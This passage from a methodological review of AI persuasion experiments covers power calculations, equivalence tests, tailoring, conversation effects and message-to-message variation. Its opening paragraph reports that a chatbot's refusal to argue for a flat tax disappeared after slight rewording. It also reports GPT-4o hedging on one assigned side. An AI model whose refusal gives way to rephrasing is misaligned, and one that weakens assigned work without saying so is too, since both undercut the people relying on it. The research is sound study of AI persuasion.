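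A chatbot may refuse to try to persuade people at all. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their chatbot before the main trial, it refused to argue for one of the 60 policies, a flat tax, in 5 out of 10 attempts. After they reworded the policy slightly, it complied in all 10. Because of these refusals, a pilot using only the original wording could have missed about half the effect the chatbot has when it cooperates. Anyone who wanted to persuade people could have found the same fix.

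A weak attempt at persuasion is harder to spot than a refusal. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had UK adults talk aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They told the model which side to take and to maintain its stance "if tenable", but didn't tell it to persuade anyone. When it argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough, it engaged with the reasons of 82.7% of the people who disagreed. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it did so for only 24.5%, and often hedged or changed the subject. It shifted opinions by 0.96 on a 0 to 10 scale in the first case and by 0.38 in the second. The researchers suspect that the model's own leanings interfered, though they acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for the second position. A safety test that used only the second position would have made the model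 look much less persuasive than it could be.

### What a claim of safety requires

To claim that a tactic is harmless, researchers need more than a nonsignificant result. They have to say how large an effect they would still call harmless, then use a confidence limit or an equivalence test to show that larger effects are implausible.

Suppose a regulator is willing to ignore effects of up to 2 points in either direction. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether the effect is above −2 points and one for whether it is below 2. If each uses the 5% level, the tactic passes when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and 2. In the 50-person-per-arm pilot, that interval extends 8.2 points to either side of the estimate, so the tactic can't pass even if the estimate is zero.

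The sample size for an equivalence test, assuming that the true effect is zero, is:

participants per arm = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance / bound²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each one-sided test. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 in the ordinary formula because the estimate can now be too high or too low, so each side gets half of the 20% risk of failure. With a standard deviation of 25 and a bound of 2 points, the trial needs about 2,700 people per arm, or about 1,350 if earlier opinions explain half the variation. A bound of 1 point would require four times as many.

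These numbers are optimistic because they are based on a true effect of exactly zero, which few tactics have. If the true effect is half a point, which the regulator would consider negligible, power with 2,700 people per arm drops from 80% to about 69%. If it is 1 point, power drops to about 43%. A team that expects a small but harmless effect should recruit more people to allow for it.

A regulator who worries only that the tactic may work too well needs just an upper limit on its effect. The trial then has to show that the effect is below 2 points, but it doesn't have to rule out a backlash. Such a trial needs about 1,930 people per arm if the true effect is zero.

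Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned an equivalence test for the plain AI label. The label changed persuasion by an estimated 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside their bound of 3.7 points. That bound was rather generous, at 29% of the shift without a label. But the interval allows a reduction of at most about 2 points, or 16% of that shift, so the trial is still useful to a reader with a stricter standard.

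An effect can also be statistically significant but harmless by the regulator's standard. An estimate of 1 point with a standard error of 0.4 has a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.8, so the tactic works, but its average effect is below the 2-point threshold. This conclusion applies only to the average effect of the trial's messages and models on its participants. It doesn't rule out strong reactions in a few of them.

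### What pilots are good for

Pilots estimate the spread of opinions much better than they estimate effects. With 100 people and a true standard deviation of 25, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 22 to 29. An error within that interval would make the planned sample at most about a third too large or a quarter too small, a far narrower range than 140 to 3,700. Liu and Yamamoto consider estimating the spread the one remaining way pilot data can usefully inform a power calculation. Even so, the wider spread of opinions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's main trial would by itself have raised the sample they needed by 22%.

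Pilots also expose practical problems. Frantzi and colleagues used a 40-person pilot to check that their question about feminism suited the study. In the main experiment, they lost 29% of the 870 people who had passed the first attention check, so they had to start with about 41% more people than they could analyse. Much of this loss seems to have been technical. Of the 254 who dropped out, 107 never opened the voice application, and in some other cases the AI failed to connect. A pilot of 100 people can't measure a 29% dropout rate precisely, but it would almost certainly show that the rate is nearer 30% than 5%, and it gives the team a chance to fix the software.

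A pilot is less useful for showing that dropout is the same in every group. Even in the main experiment, Frantzi and colleagues had to rely on a nonsignificant test (p = 0.064) to argue that dropout didn't depend on the condition. This is weak reassurance because, as with a nonsignificant effect, the sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

Researchers can also read the pilot conversations to check whether the AI made the intended arguments and whether people understood them. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants misidentified the AI's position in almost 10% of cases. If researchers find a problem like this in a pilot, they can rewrite the messages before spending most of their money.

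### Two plans and the questions they suit

Wu and colleagues used a 57-person pilot in a mostly sensible way. They wanted to know whether detailed responses change beliefs more than brief ones, and how much it matters whether the AI sounds unsure, neutral or very confident. They fitted a statistical model to the pilot data and kept its estimates of how much people and claims vary, but replaced its estimates of the effects they wanted to test with target values. They then simulated studies with 100 to 500 participants. About 300 participants gave over 80% power, and they ended up with 304.

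Each person judged 24 claims under all six combinations of detail and confidence, so the study compared people with themselves and collected about 7,300 judgements. That is a big advantage over a trial in which each person sees one message.

The target values are harder to defend because they are large, though Wu and colleagues describe them as plausible. The target for detail was 0.6 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds that someone switches sides by 1.8. If 20% of people would switch after a brief response, about 31% would switch after a detailed one. The estimated effect was even larger, at 0.87 with a standard error of 0.18, so the sample was big enough to detect the effect of detail.

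The study was less suited to testing the interaction between detail and confidence. It was designed to detect an interaction of −0.6, large enough to cancel the whole expected benefit of detail. Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction. But if the study had about 80% power for an interaction of that size, it had only about 29% for one half as large. So if confidence makes detail somewhat less persuasive, the study could easily have missed it.

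The conclusion that a neutral tone works best is also less certain than the finding about detail. Neutral responses moved beliefs 5.8 points more than unsure ones, and very confident responses moved them 3.4 points more than unsure ones, each with a standard error of 1.2. The difference between neutral and very confident responses is 2.4 points. Its standard error should also be about 1.2, because the conditions contained similar numbers of judgements, so the difference is borderline significant.

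Frantzi and colleagues took their effect size from convention instead of a pilot. They assumed an f of 0.20, which they call small to medium. For two equal groups, f is half of d, so this corresponds to a d of 0.40, or 10 points at a standard deviation of 25. The same d corresponds to fewer points if adjusting for earlier opinions has already reduced the spread, as it does in their analysis. Their sample-size calculation gave a minimum of 277 people, or about 70 in each of four groups. They planned for 325 and eventually analysed 616.

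The extra participants made the smaller effects easier to detect. Frantzi and colleagues compared three groups that talked to the AI with a control group that recorded its own thoughts. The shifts of 0.96 and 0.38 had standard errors of 0.16 and 0.12. In the third group, an AI with no assigned position moved opinions by 0.37 (standard error 0.14) towards "not far enough". If these estimates are close to the true effects, a study of 277 people would have had about 98% power to detect the shift of 0.96, but only about 58% for 0.38 and 40% for 0.37. The conventional effect size was therefore a suitable planning assumption only for the largest effect.

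Even 616 people would often be too few to compare tactics. With standard errors of about 0.14, the study could reliably detect differences of at least about 0.4 on its scale, or 4 points out of 100. With 277 people, the limit would have been about 6 points. If two good tactics differ by 1 point, a study of either size would most likely find no significant difference between them.

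## What small and mid-sized trials left unsettled

Unlike a leaflet, an AI system can hold a conversation and tailor its arguments to one person. Trials with a few hundred people per group found no clear benefit from conversation and gave conflicting results on tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 participants, found a clear benefit from conversation and a very small one from tailoring. Sample size explains much of the confusion about tailoring but little of the disagreement about conversation.

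### Conversation against a fixed message

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in the classroom with 1,819. OpenAI's GPT-4 argued against each participant's view, or for one side if the participant was neutral. Each experiment had four treatment groups of about 310 people. The first group read a generic message, and the second read one tailored to their background and politics. The third had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly. The fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling. GPT-4 asked this group questions meant to lead them to persuade themselves, and offered no new arguments. Control participants read or chatted about board games.

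The researchers predicted that persuasion would increase in that order. Instead, the two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the motivational interview often had the weakest. The typical effect was 2.5 to 4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with 200-word static messages written by the same model. The static messages shifted opinions by 6.1 points with GPT-4o and 6.9 points with GPT-4.5. Conversations shifted them 2.94 points more with GPT-4o (95% interval 1.45 to 4.43) and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5 (2.55 to 4.65), so conversation was about 50% more persuasive.

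Argyle and colleagues could probably have detected an advantage of 2.94 points. Their main results compare each treatment with the control group, but their power analysis allows a rough calculation for differences between treatments. They say they had enough power to detect differences of 2 points, or about 1.5 by a calculation made after data collection. If they used the conventional 80% power, the standard error of such a difference was 0.5 to 0.7 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.1 to 1.4 points on either side of the estimate. If conversation and message did equally well, each experiment rules out an advantage of 2.94 points. Even if conversation came out 1 point ahead, the interval would end at about 2.4.

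That is high precision for groups of 310. If the standard deviation were 25 points, groups of that size would have 80% power only for differences of 5.6 points or more. But Argyle and colleagues analysed how much each person's answers changed, and their power figures imply the changes had a standard deviation of only 7 to 9 points.

The comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues is no more precise. For GPT-4.5, it uses about 3,550 of the 76,977 participants and has a standard error of 0.54 points. If the advantage in the American experiments was close to zero, it was at least four standard errors below the 3.60 points in the British one. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the cause is probably some difference between the trials.

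One possible explanation is that the studies measured different outcomes. Argyle and colleagues asked about broad attitudes, such as whether the country should admit more immigrants and spend more on border security. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about the specific policy the AI had argued for, which is probably easier to shift. Static messages had about half as large an effect in the American experiments as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. If conversation increases the effect by the same proportion everywhere, it would add 1.5 points to a 3-point effect, which is at the limit of what one of the American experiments could detect alone. Together, the two experiments could rule out a 1.5-point advantage if the average advantage they observed was near zero, but not if it was much above half a point.

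The American conversations also lasted a few minutes at most, while the British ones averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of interaction, so they checked that GPT-4 made much the same arguments in every group. Hackenburg and colleagues let the AI raise facts and arguments that would not have fit in a 200-word text. Their result shows that a long conversation persuades more than a short text, which is what a campaign needs to know, but part of the advantage may come from the extra material. A trial could separate the effect of interaction from that of the extra material by adding a static text as long as the conversation.

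The models and issues may also matter. GPT-4 is older than both models in the British comparison, and immigration and classroom politics are unusually divisive in the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues got similar results with ten issues in one study and almost 700 in another, so their finding doesn't depend on a favorable choice of British issues. The audience is a less likely explanation. Most of the American participants heard arguments against their own view, but in the British experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI moved 15.2 points, compared with an average of 9.4.

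The advantage of conversation may also be short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again a month later, the effect of a GPT-4o conversation had fallen to 3.17 points and that of the static message to 3.00. The advantage had shrunk by 2.84 points, with an interval from 0.47 to 5.21.

### The evidence on tailoring

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans took part in 600 short, structured debates on topics such as school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. That gave 150 debates in each of four groups. The researchers did not calculate the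 sample size in advance, and say it was similar to those in earlier publications.

"On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4" compared each group with debates between two people who had no personal data about each other. Participants' odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 and it had personal data about them (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). When GPT-4 had no personal data, the odds were 21.9% higher (interval −16.2% to 77.3%).

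The 81.2% figure compares an AI that has personal data with a human who has none, so it doesn't measure the effect of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. On that basis, its experiment used personalised messages in every AI condition, so it can't show whether personalisation helps.

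Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with and without personal data. They originally reported a significant difference (P = 0.04) and concluded that the personalised version was much more persuasive. In September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The correct figures are a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, and P = 0.07. This means that when one version was more persuasive than the other, it would be the personalised one about 60% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 69%. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison can't establish a benefit from personalisation because the groups were small.

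*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used a much larger sample of 8,587 Americans and found no benefit from tailoring messages to their readers. Each participant read a 200-word message written by GPT-4 on one of four issues. The message was either generic, tailored to between one and nine of the participant's attributes, such as religion, occupation and party, or tailored to attributes the participant didn't have. The generic messages shifted opinions by 6.20 points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between the first two was not significant (P = 0.226), and giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't clearly help.

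The confidence interval for the benefit of correct tailoring, calculated from the P value, is about −3.6 to 0.8 points, which is wide for such a large sample. Hackenburg and Margetts didn't ask for participants' opinions before the message, so they couldn't adjust for them to reduce noise. The results also varied between issues, with tailoring 1.65 points ahead on digital privacy and 4.65 points behind on sanctions against China. With only four issues that differ this much, recruiting more people would not make the average a much more precise guide to other issues.

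Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising a conversation. They gave the AI the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and used personal data to pick the most promising of several replies. Averaged over the three, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No individual estimate exceeded 1 point.

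The table converts the odds from the debate trial into points so that all these results are on one scale. In a simpler analysis by Salvi and colleagues, the 81.2% corresponded to 0.36 steps on their 1-to-5 scale, or 9 points out of 100. If points are proportional to the logarithm of the odds ratio, 48.7% is about 6 points.

| Trial | Participants | Format | Benefit of tailoring, in points | 95% interval |
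|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Debate | about 6 | about −0.4 to 12 |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 in two experiments | Static message | no clear benefit | about 1.1 to 1.4 either side, per experiment |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Static message | −1.4 | about −3.6 to 0.8 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Conversation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

A true benefit of 0.43 points is compatible with every row, assuming the estimates of Argyle and colleagues were close to zero. The debate trial had almost no chance of detecting a benefit that small, because its estimate had to reach about 6.4 points, 15 times as much, to be statistically significant.

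The 0.43 points measure the benefit of giving the AI personal data in advance. Even without such data, a chatbot can adapt to what people tell it during the conversation, so the total benefit of adapting to the listener may be larger.

Some psychologists think these trials used the wrong kind of data. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) matched messages to people's psychological profiles and found that the matched messages had more influence. Their seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total, or about 255 each. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) report a small advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality, but they measured how persuasive the advertisements seemed to people.

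Teeny and Matz argued in a letter that Hackenburg and Margetts's null result was to be expected, because GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages and had only simple demographic data to work with. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that they haven't shown that personalisation can't work. They defend their choice of attributes on the grounds that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns have this information. They also note that they measured changes in attitude directly, unlike several of the studies that Teeny and Matz cite. Their reply is strong if the concern is what campaigns can do now, but weaker if the concern is a chatbot that has talked to someone for months and can draw on far more information than their age and party. None of the trials in the table tested a chatbot with that kind of history.

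### Why tailoring needs people to respond differently

Suppose a campaign has two messages. Message A moves young people by 4 points and old people by 2, while message B does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves opinion by 3 points on average, and sending each group its better message moves it by 4, so tailoring gains 1 point.

Suppose message A moves young people by 5 points and old people by 3, while message B moves them by 4 and 2. Young people respond more to both messages, so a campaign could save money by contacting only them. But A is the better message for both groups, so the campaign gains nothing by tailoring messages to age. Tailoring helps only when different messages work best on different people.

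How often that happens is disputed. Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested messages in advance and used machine learning on the results to choose the best one for each kind of person. Hackenburg and Margetts call this the most extensive evaluation up to that point and report that the approach beat untargeted messages, though the advantage depended on the issue. GPT-4, by contrast, inferred what would work from a list of attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that such inferences may be wrong or stereotyped, which would explain why tailoring could work in one trial and not in the other.

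The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* that the same information tends to move people in different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. If so, the best message for one group will usually be good for the others, and tailoring can't add much. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their 0.43-point result as support for theories that assume small differences between people.

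The evidence that different groups move in parallel has the same weakness as other null results, because detecting a difference in effects between groups takes so many participants. Even the advertising experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck were too small to show whether Democrats respond more than Republicans. Argyle and colleagues found no significant differences between their treatments in any group of participants with similar initial opinions, and call this homogeneity striking. But some of those groups had only about 50 to 60 people per treatment, too few to detect differences smaller than roughly 4 or 5 points, which is more than the typical effect of the treatments.

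A significant difference between groups can be misleading too. Hackenburg and Margetts checked whether the effect of tailored messages varied with six traits and found a difference only for age, with the views of people over 45 shifting more. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%.

### When one trial is significant and another is not

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, reviewed an early version of the debate trial and inferred that personalisation was crucial to GPT-4's performance, because GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans with personal data (81.2%) but not without it (21.9%). This inference makes the mistake that Data Colada describes for subgroups, because the difference between the two results is not itself significant (P = 0.07).

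The same reasoning applies to separate trials. To find out whether they disagree, a reader should subtract one estimate from the other and calculate the standard error of the difference:

standard error of the difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

The debate trial estimated the benefit of tailoring at about 6 points, with a standard error of 3.3, while Hackenburg and colleagues estimated it at 0.43 points, with a standard error of 0.11. The difference is 5.6 points, with an interval from about −0.9 to 12. Because that interval includes zero, the two trials may have measured the same effect, even though one estimate is 14 times the other.

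Two nonsignificant results can also differ significantly from each other. Neither the debate trial nor Hackenburg and Margetts found a significant effect of tailoring, but their estimates of 6 and −1.4 points differ by 7.4 points, with an interval from about 0.6 to 14. The conversion from odds is too rough to support a firm conclusion, and a debate is very different from a 200-word message.

A non-significant difference between two messages does not show that they are equally persuasive. In the trial by Hackenburg and Margetts, correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from generic ones or from wrongly tailored ones. If they were equal to both, generic and wrongly tailored messages would also be equal to each other, but generic messages were significantly more persuasive, by about 3 points (P = 0.016).

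*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more donations than generic ones in its second study but not its first, and suggests that writers and recipients were better matched in the second. That may be true, but the difference between the studies needs explaining only if it is larger than chance would produce.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results on personalisation show that counting significant findings can be misleading. Their pooled figure of 0.43 points combines 11 estimates from different models, conversations and training methods. These estimates vary about as much as chance alone would predict. Cochran's Q, a standard test for excess variation, is about 9.9, and its expected value would be 10 if the true benefit were identical in all of them. Yet only four of the estimates are significant, and two of the other seven are slightly negative. Someone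 who read them as 11 separate trials might conclude that the evidence was mixed and start looking for reasons why personalisation worked in some cases and failed in others.

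## Single AI-written messages tested on 25,982 people

Individual messages vary widely in persuasiveness, unlike the estimates of what tailoring adds, and researchers who test only a few messages can mistake that variation for a difference between tactics. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the size of this variation by testing 720 messages from 24 AI models on 25,982 US adults. Several of the same researchers later ran the British conversation experiments.

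The study mainly tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

### How the trial worked

The researchers chose 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families (Pythia, Qwen 1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon). These had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and models within a family mostly shared a design and training data. The other two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the best commercial models when the trial ran in April and May 2024. Their sizes were secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters each and checked that larger guesses gave similar results. Much stronger models have since replaced all 24, so the trial is a better guide to how messages vary than to how persuasive AI is now.

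The open-weight models had learned to continue a text but not to follow instructions, so the researchers trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers. They did not train any of the models to persuade. In a pilot with 2,325 people, they compared versions of a Llama 2 model trained on such examples with the version that Meta, its developer, had trained to follow instructions. They found no significant difference and concluded that 10,000 examples were enough to match Meta's version. But the pilot had four versions and perhaps 465 readers for each, which gave it 80% power only for differences of about 4.6 points or more.

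In the main trial, each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of 10 policy positions, with a slightly different prompt for each message. The positions included abolishing the electoral college, privatising more of veterans' healthcare and requiring Medicaid recipients to work. The benchmark was 10 human-written messages, one per issue, which had changed people's opinions in an earlier study.

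The researchers randomly assigned each participant one issue, then assigned 75% of participants to read an AI message, 5% to read the human-written message and 20% to a control group that read nothing. Everyone answered four questions about the policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers hadn't asked for opinions beforehand, so they could adjust only for party, ideology and political knowledge.

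The assignment probabilities imply about 2,400 readers for each of the four largest models (roughly 81 per message) and about 350 for each of the 14 smallest (roughly 12 per message). Twelve readers are far too few to measure the effect of one message, but the researchers wanted to learn about models and about messages in general.

### What model size added

A message from a model of average size shifted opinions by 5.77 points (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48). Each 2.7-fold increase in the number of parameters (one unit on the natural log scale) added 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87), so doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten added about 2.9.

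Hackenburg and colleagues give the average model size as 37.9 billion parameters, the ordinary mean of the 24 sizes. But their analysis used the logarithm of size, and the average on that scale corresponds to about 6 billion. The 5.77-point figure therefore probably applies to a model of about 6 billion parameters.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had published the same estimates nine months earlier in a preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), with bolder conclusions. They suggested that further increases in model size "will not" make messages much more persuasive. In the journal version, they changed this to "may not" and stopped calling the pattern a law.

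The cautious wording fits the data better. On a logarithmic curve, each extra billion parameters adds less than the one before, but each tenfold increase still adds 2.9 points, half the average effect. A ceiling would require the gain from each tenfold increase to shrink too. To look for one, the researchers fitted several other curves after seeing the data. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which does flatten and predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A power-law curve predicts a gain of up to 5 points, and the original logarithmic curve about 5.8.

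The data only weakly favour the log-logistic curve's prediction over the others. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the rest, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. AIC, a measure of fit that penalises complicated curves, favoured the log-logistic more clearly. The evidence comes from 24 models, only two of which had more than 72 billion parameters.

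Comparisons between individual models are also inconclusive. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model about one fortieth of its assumed size. But only about 350 people read the smaller model's messages, so the comparison had 80% power only for gaps of at least 4 points. The researchers also picked Qwen1.5-7B as an example after seeing how all the small models had done, so its result may be partly due to luck. No model significantly outperformed the human messages, but the trial could easily have missed an advantage of 3 points because it used only one human message per issue.

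Larger models may have done better mainly because they made fewer basic mistakes. The researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. GPT-4 scored the messages after it had agreed with human raters on 96% of judgements in a sample of 200. Models with an average score of 2 or less didn't persuade people, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always scored 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, the benefit of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

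This fits the idea that size adds little once a model can reliably write a coherent argument. But larger models also tended to score higher, so the effects of size and score are hard to separate with 24 models. The researchers acknowledge that the score may be a proxy for another ability they didn't measure.

Other features of the messages, including their length and their use of moral or emotional language, didn't significantly predict how persuasive a model was. The researchers never told a model to use moral or emotional appeals, so the trial didn't test those appeals as tactics. It also didn't cover conversation or special training, but Hackenburg and colleagues later tested 19 models in conversation, including some they had trained to persuade.

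### Messages varied more than models

To measure how much the messages' effects truly differed, Hackenburg and colleagues first estimated the effect of each of the 720 messages and its standard error. They then used a random-effects meta-analysis, a statistical model that calculates how much the estimates would vary by chance and attributes the remaining variation to real differences.

For example, a message from Claude 3 Opus had about 81 readers. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, its estimated effect has a standard error of about 2.8 points, ignoring the uncertainty in the control group. The estimated effects of Claude's messages on an issue would therefore have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points even if the messages were equally persuasive. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 3.42 points, the standard deviation of the estimates rises to √(2.8² + 3.42²),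 or about 4.4 points.

The table shows the researchers' estimates of the real variation.

| What varies | Standard deviation of true effects, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the same model on the same issue | 3.42 | 2.86 to 3.98 |
| Issues | 2.32 | 1.21 to 4.41 |
| Models, after accounting for size | 0.98 | 0.11 to 1.77 |

These figures imply that two messages from the same model on the same issue typically differ by 3.9 points, while two models of the same size differ by 1.1. If the average message shifts opinions by 5.77 points, about 95% of messages have true effects between −0.9 and 12.5. About one in 20 has no effect or moves opinions away from the position it argues for.

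The 0.98 excludes differences due to model size. With those included, the averages of the 24 models would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. This is still less than the variation between messages, even though the largest model had at least 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

The 3.42 may be too high for current models, because some of the smallest models in the trial increased the variation by writing incoherent messages or arguing for the wrong side. A model that rarely makes such mistakes would probably produce more consistent messages. The figure may also include differences in how well a model argued particular issues. If a model was unusually good on one issue, all three of its messages on that issue would benefit, but the analysis had no separate term for this and would have counted it as variation between messages.

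### What more participants cannot fix

Suppose researchers compare two tactics, each with n readers and m messages, and each message has the same number of readers. If messages vary as much as they did in this trial, the uncertainty about the difference between the tactics has two parts:

standard error of the difference = √(2 × (25²/n + 3.42²/m))

The first part shrinks as more people participate, but the second shrinks only when researchers add messages. By the same formula, the standard error of the difference between two models with 30 messages each, as in this trial, would be about 0.9 points even with unlimited readers. With one message each, it would be 4.8 points.

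| Messages per tactic | Standard error, 1,000 people per tactic | Standard error, 10,000 people per tactic | Standard error, unlimited people | Minimum detectable effect, unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

In the first row, recruiting ten times as many people barely helps. If one tactic is 1 point better on average, a random message using it will still be less persuasive than a random message using the other tactic about 42% of the time. In those cases, researchers running a huge trial of the two messages would confidently conclude that the wrong tactic is better.

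To detect a 1-point difference with 80% power, researchers need at least 184 messages per tactic, even with unlimited participants. With 400 messages they need about 18,100 people per tactic, and with 1,000 messages about 12,000. The standard formula gives 9,800 because it ignores differences between messages. Spreading the same number of readers over more messages reduces the uncertainty from those differences and leaves the uncertainty from differences between readers unchanged. When an AI can write the messages at almost no cost, researchers have little reason to use only a few.

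In a trial of conversations, every participant gets a different text, so each new participant adds a new sample of what the AI says. The second part therefore shrinks along with the first. But if the researchers use only one set of instructions to the AI for a tactic, they still have only one sample of how someone might write those instructions.

The choice of issues creates a similar problem. Researchers normally test both tactics on the same issues, so an issue on which people are easy to persuade raises the measured effect of both. But one tactic may have a larger advantage on some issues than on others. This adds a third part to the uncertainty, equal to the variance of that advantage across issues divided by the number of issues. If a tactic is 1 point better on average and its advantage has a standard deviation of 1 point across issues, researchers need at least eight issues to detect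 the average advantage with 80% power.

The benefit of model size varied between issues, with an average of 1.26 points per unit of log size and a standard deviation of 0.87. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues say this may partly reflect how persuadable people were on each issue. Messages had large effects on opinions about veterans' healthcare and small effects on opinions about affirmative action, so a model that was a fifth more persuasive on every issue would gain more points on veterans' healthcare.

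When researchers compare a message with no message, the differences between issues don't cancel. The 5.77-point estimate has a standard error of about 0.87 points. The 10 issues alone contribute 2.32/√10, or 0.73 points, which accounts for roughly 70% of the variance. With an unlimited number of people but the same issues and messages, the standard error would have fallen only to about 0.77 points.

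### Treating messages as a sample

The psychologist Herbert Clark made the same argument about studies of language in 1973. To test whether people recognise one kind of word faster than another, researchers have to choose some words of each kind. A standard analysis treats the participants as a sample from a larger population but treats the chosen words as if no others existed. This error became known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

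Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Their examples include experiments in which photographs of a few people represent a whole ethnic group. They recommend mixed models, which simultaneously estimate the variation between participants and between stimuli (here, the words, photographs or messages). Wolsiefer explains that without this step, the results generalise to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli.

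Ignoring the variation between messages can produce many false positives. Suppose two tactics are equally persuasive on average, and researchers test one message from each on 1,000 people per message. If messages vary by 3.42 points, an ordinary test will find a significant difference about 66% of the time, or 89% of the time with 10,000 people per message. The difference between the two texts is usually real, but it is very weak evidence about the tactics. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found a similar problem in simulated language experiments, where the false-positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

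A correct analysis avoids these false positives but can't make up for having too few messages. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when every participant responds to the same sample of stimuli, power usually approaches a maximum below 100% as the number of participants grows. That maximum can be low if there are few stimuli. In the two-tactic example, power to detect a 1-point difference can never exceed about 20% with 30 messages per tactic, however many people take part, and it stays near 5% with one message per tactic.

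Data Colada objects that methodologists who call for dozens or hundreds of stimuli have paid little attention to how to choose them. They tend to assume that any set of stimuli is a representative sample, but it may be more urgent to make sure that the stimuli work for the reason the researchers have in mind. For instance, 100 messages that all combine a moral appeal with a new fact can't show that the moral appeal is what persuades people.

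AI-written messages satisfy the sampling assumption unusually well, because researchers who give a model the same instructions repeatedly and keep everything it writes have a random sample of its responses to those instructions. In the 25,982-person trial, however, the researchers chose the issues from an earlier study because people had proved persuadable on them and because neither party's supporters held extreme views on average. The interval around 5.77 points therefore applies, at best, to issues of that kind.

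### Variation among human-made messages

This variation also occurs in messages written by people. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, compared 14 types of argument common in British politics, such as appeals to expert authority, moral appeals, metaphors and personal attacks. They wrote one argument of each type for and against each of 12 policies, for a total of 336 arguments, or 24 per type, often adapting speeches from Parliament. In June 2019, 3,317 people each saw four pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one in each pair.

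Appeals to authority did best on average, and personal attacks and metaphors did worst. Most of the other differences were too small for a reliable ranking. The researchers estimated only a 53% probability that appeals to authority were truly the strongest type.

Persuasiveness varied much more among arguments of the same type than among the averages for each type. Comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for nationalising the railways and among the least persuasive for closing large shops on Boxing Day. A researcher who tested them on only one of those policies could have concluded that they were the best tactic or the worst. Some types, including metaphors, were more consistent, so the number of messages a trial needs may depend on the tactic.

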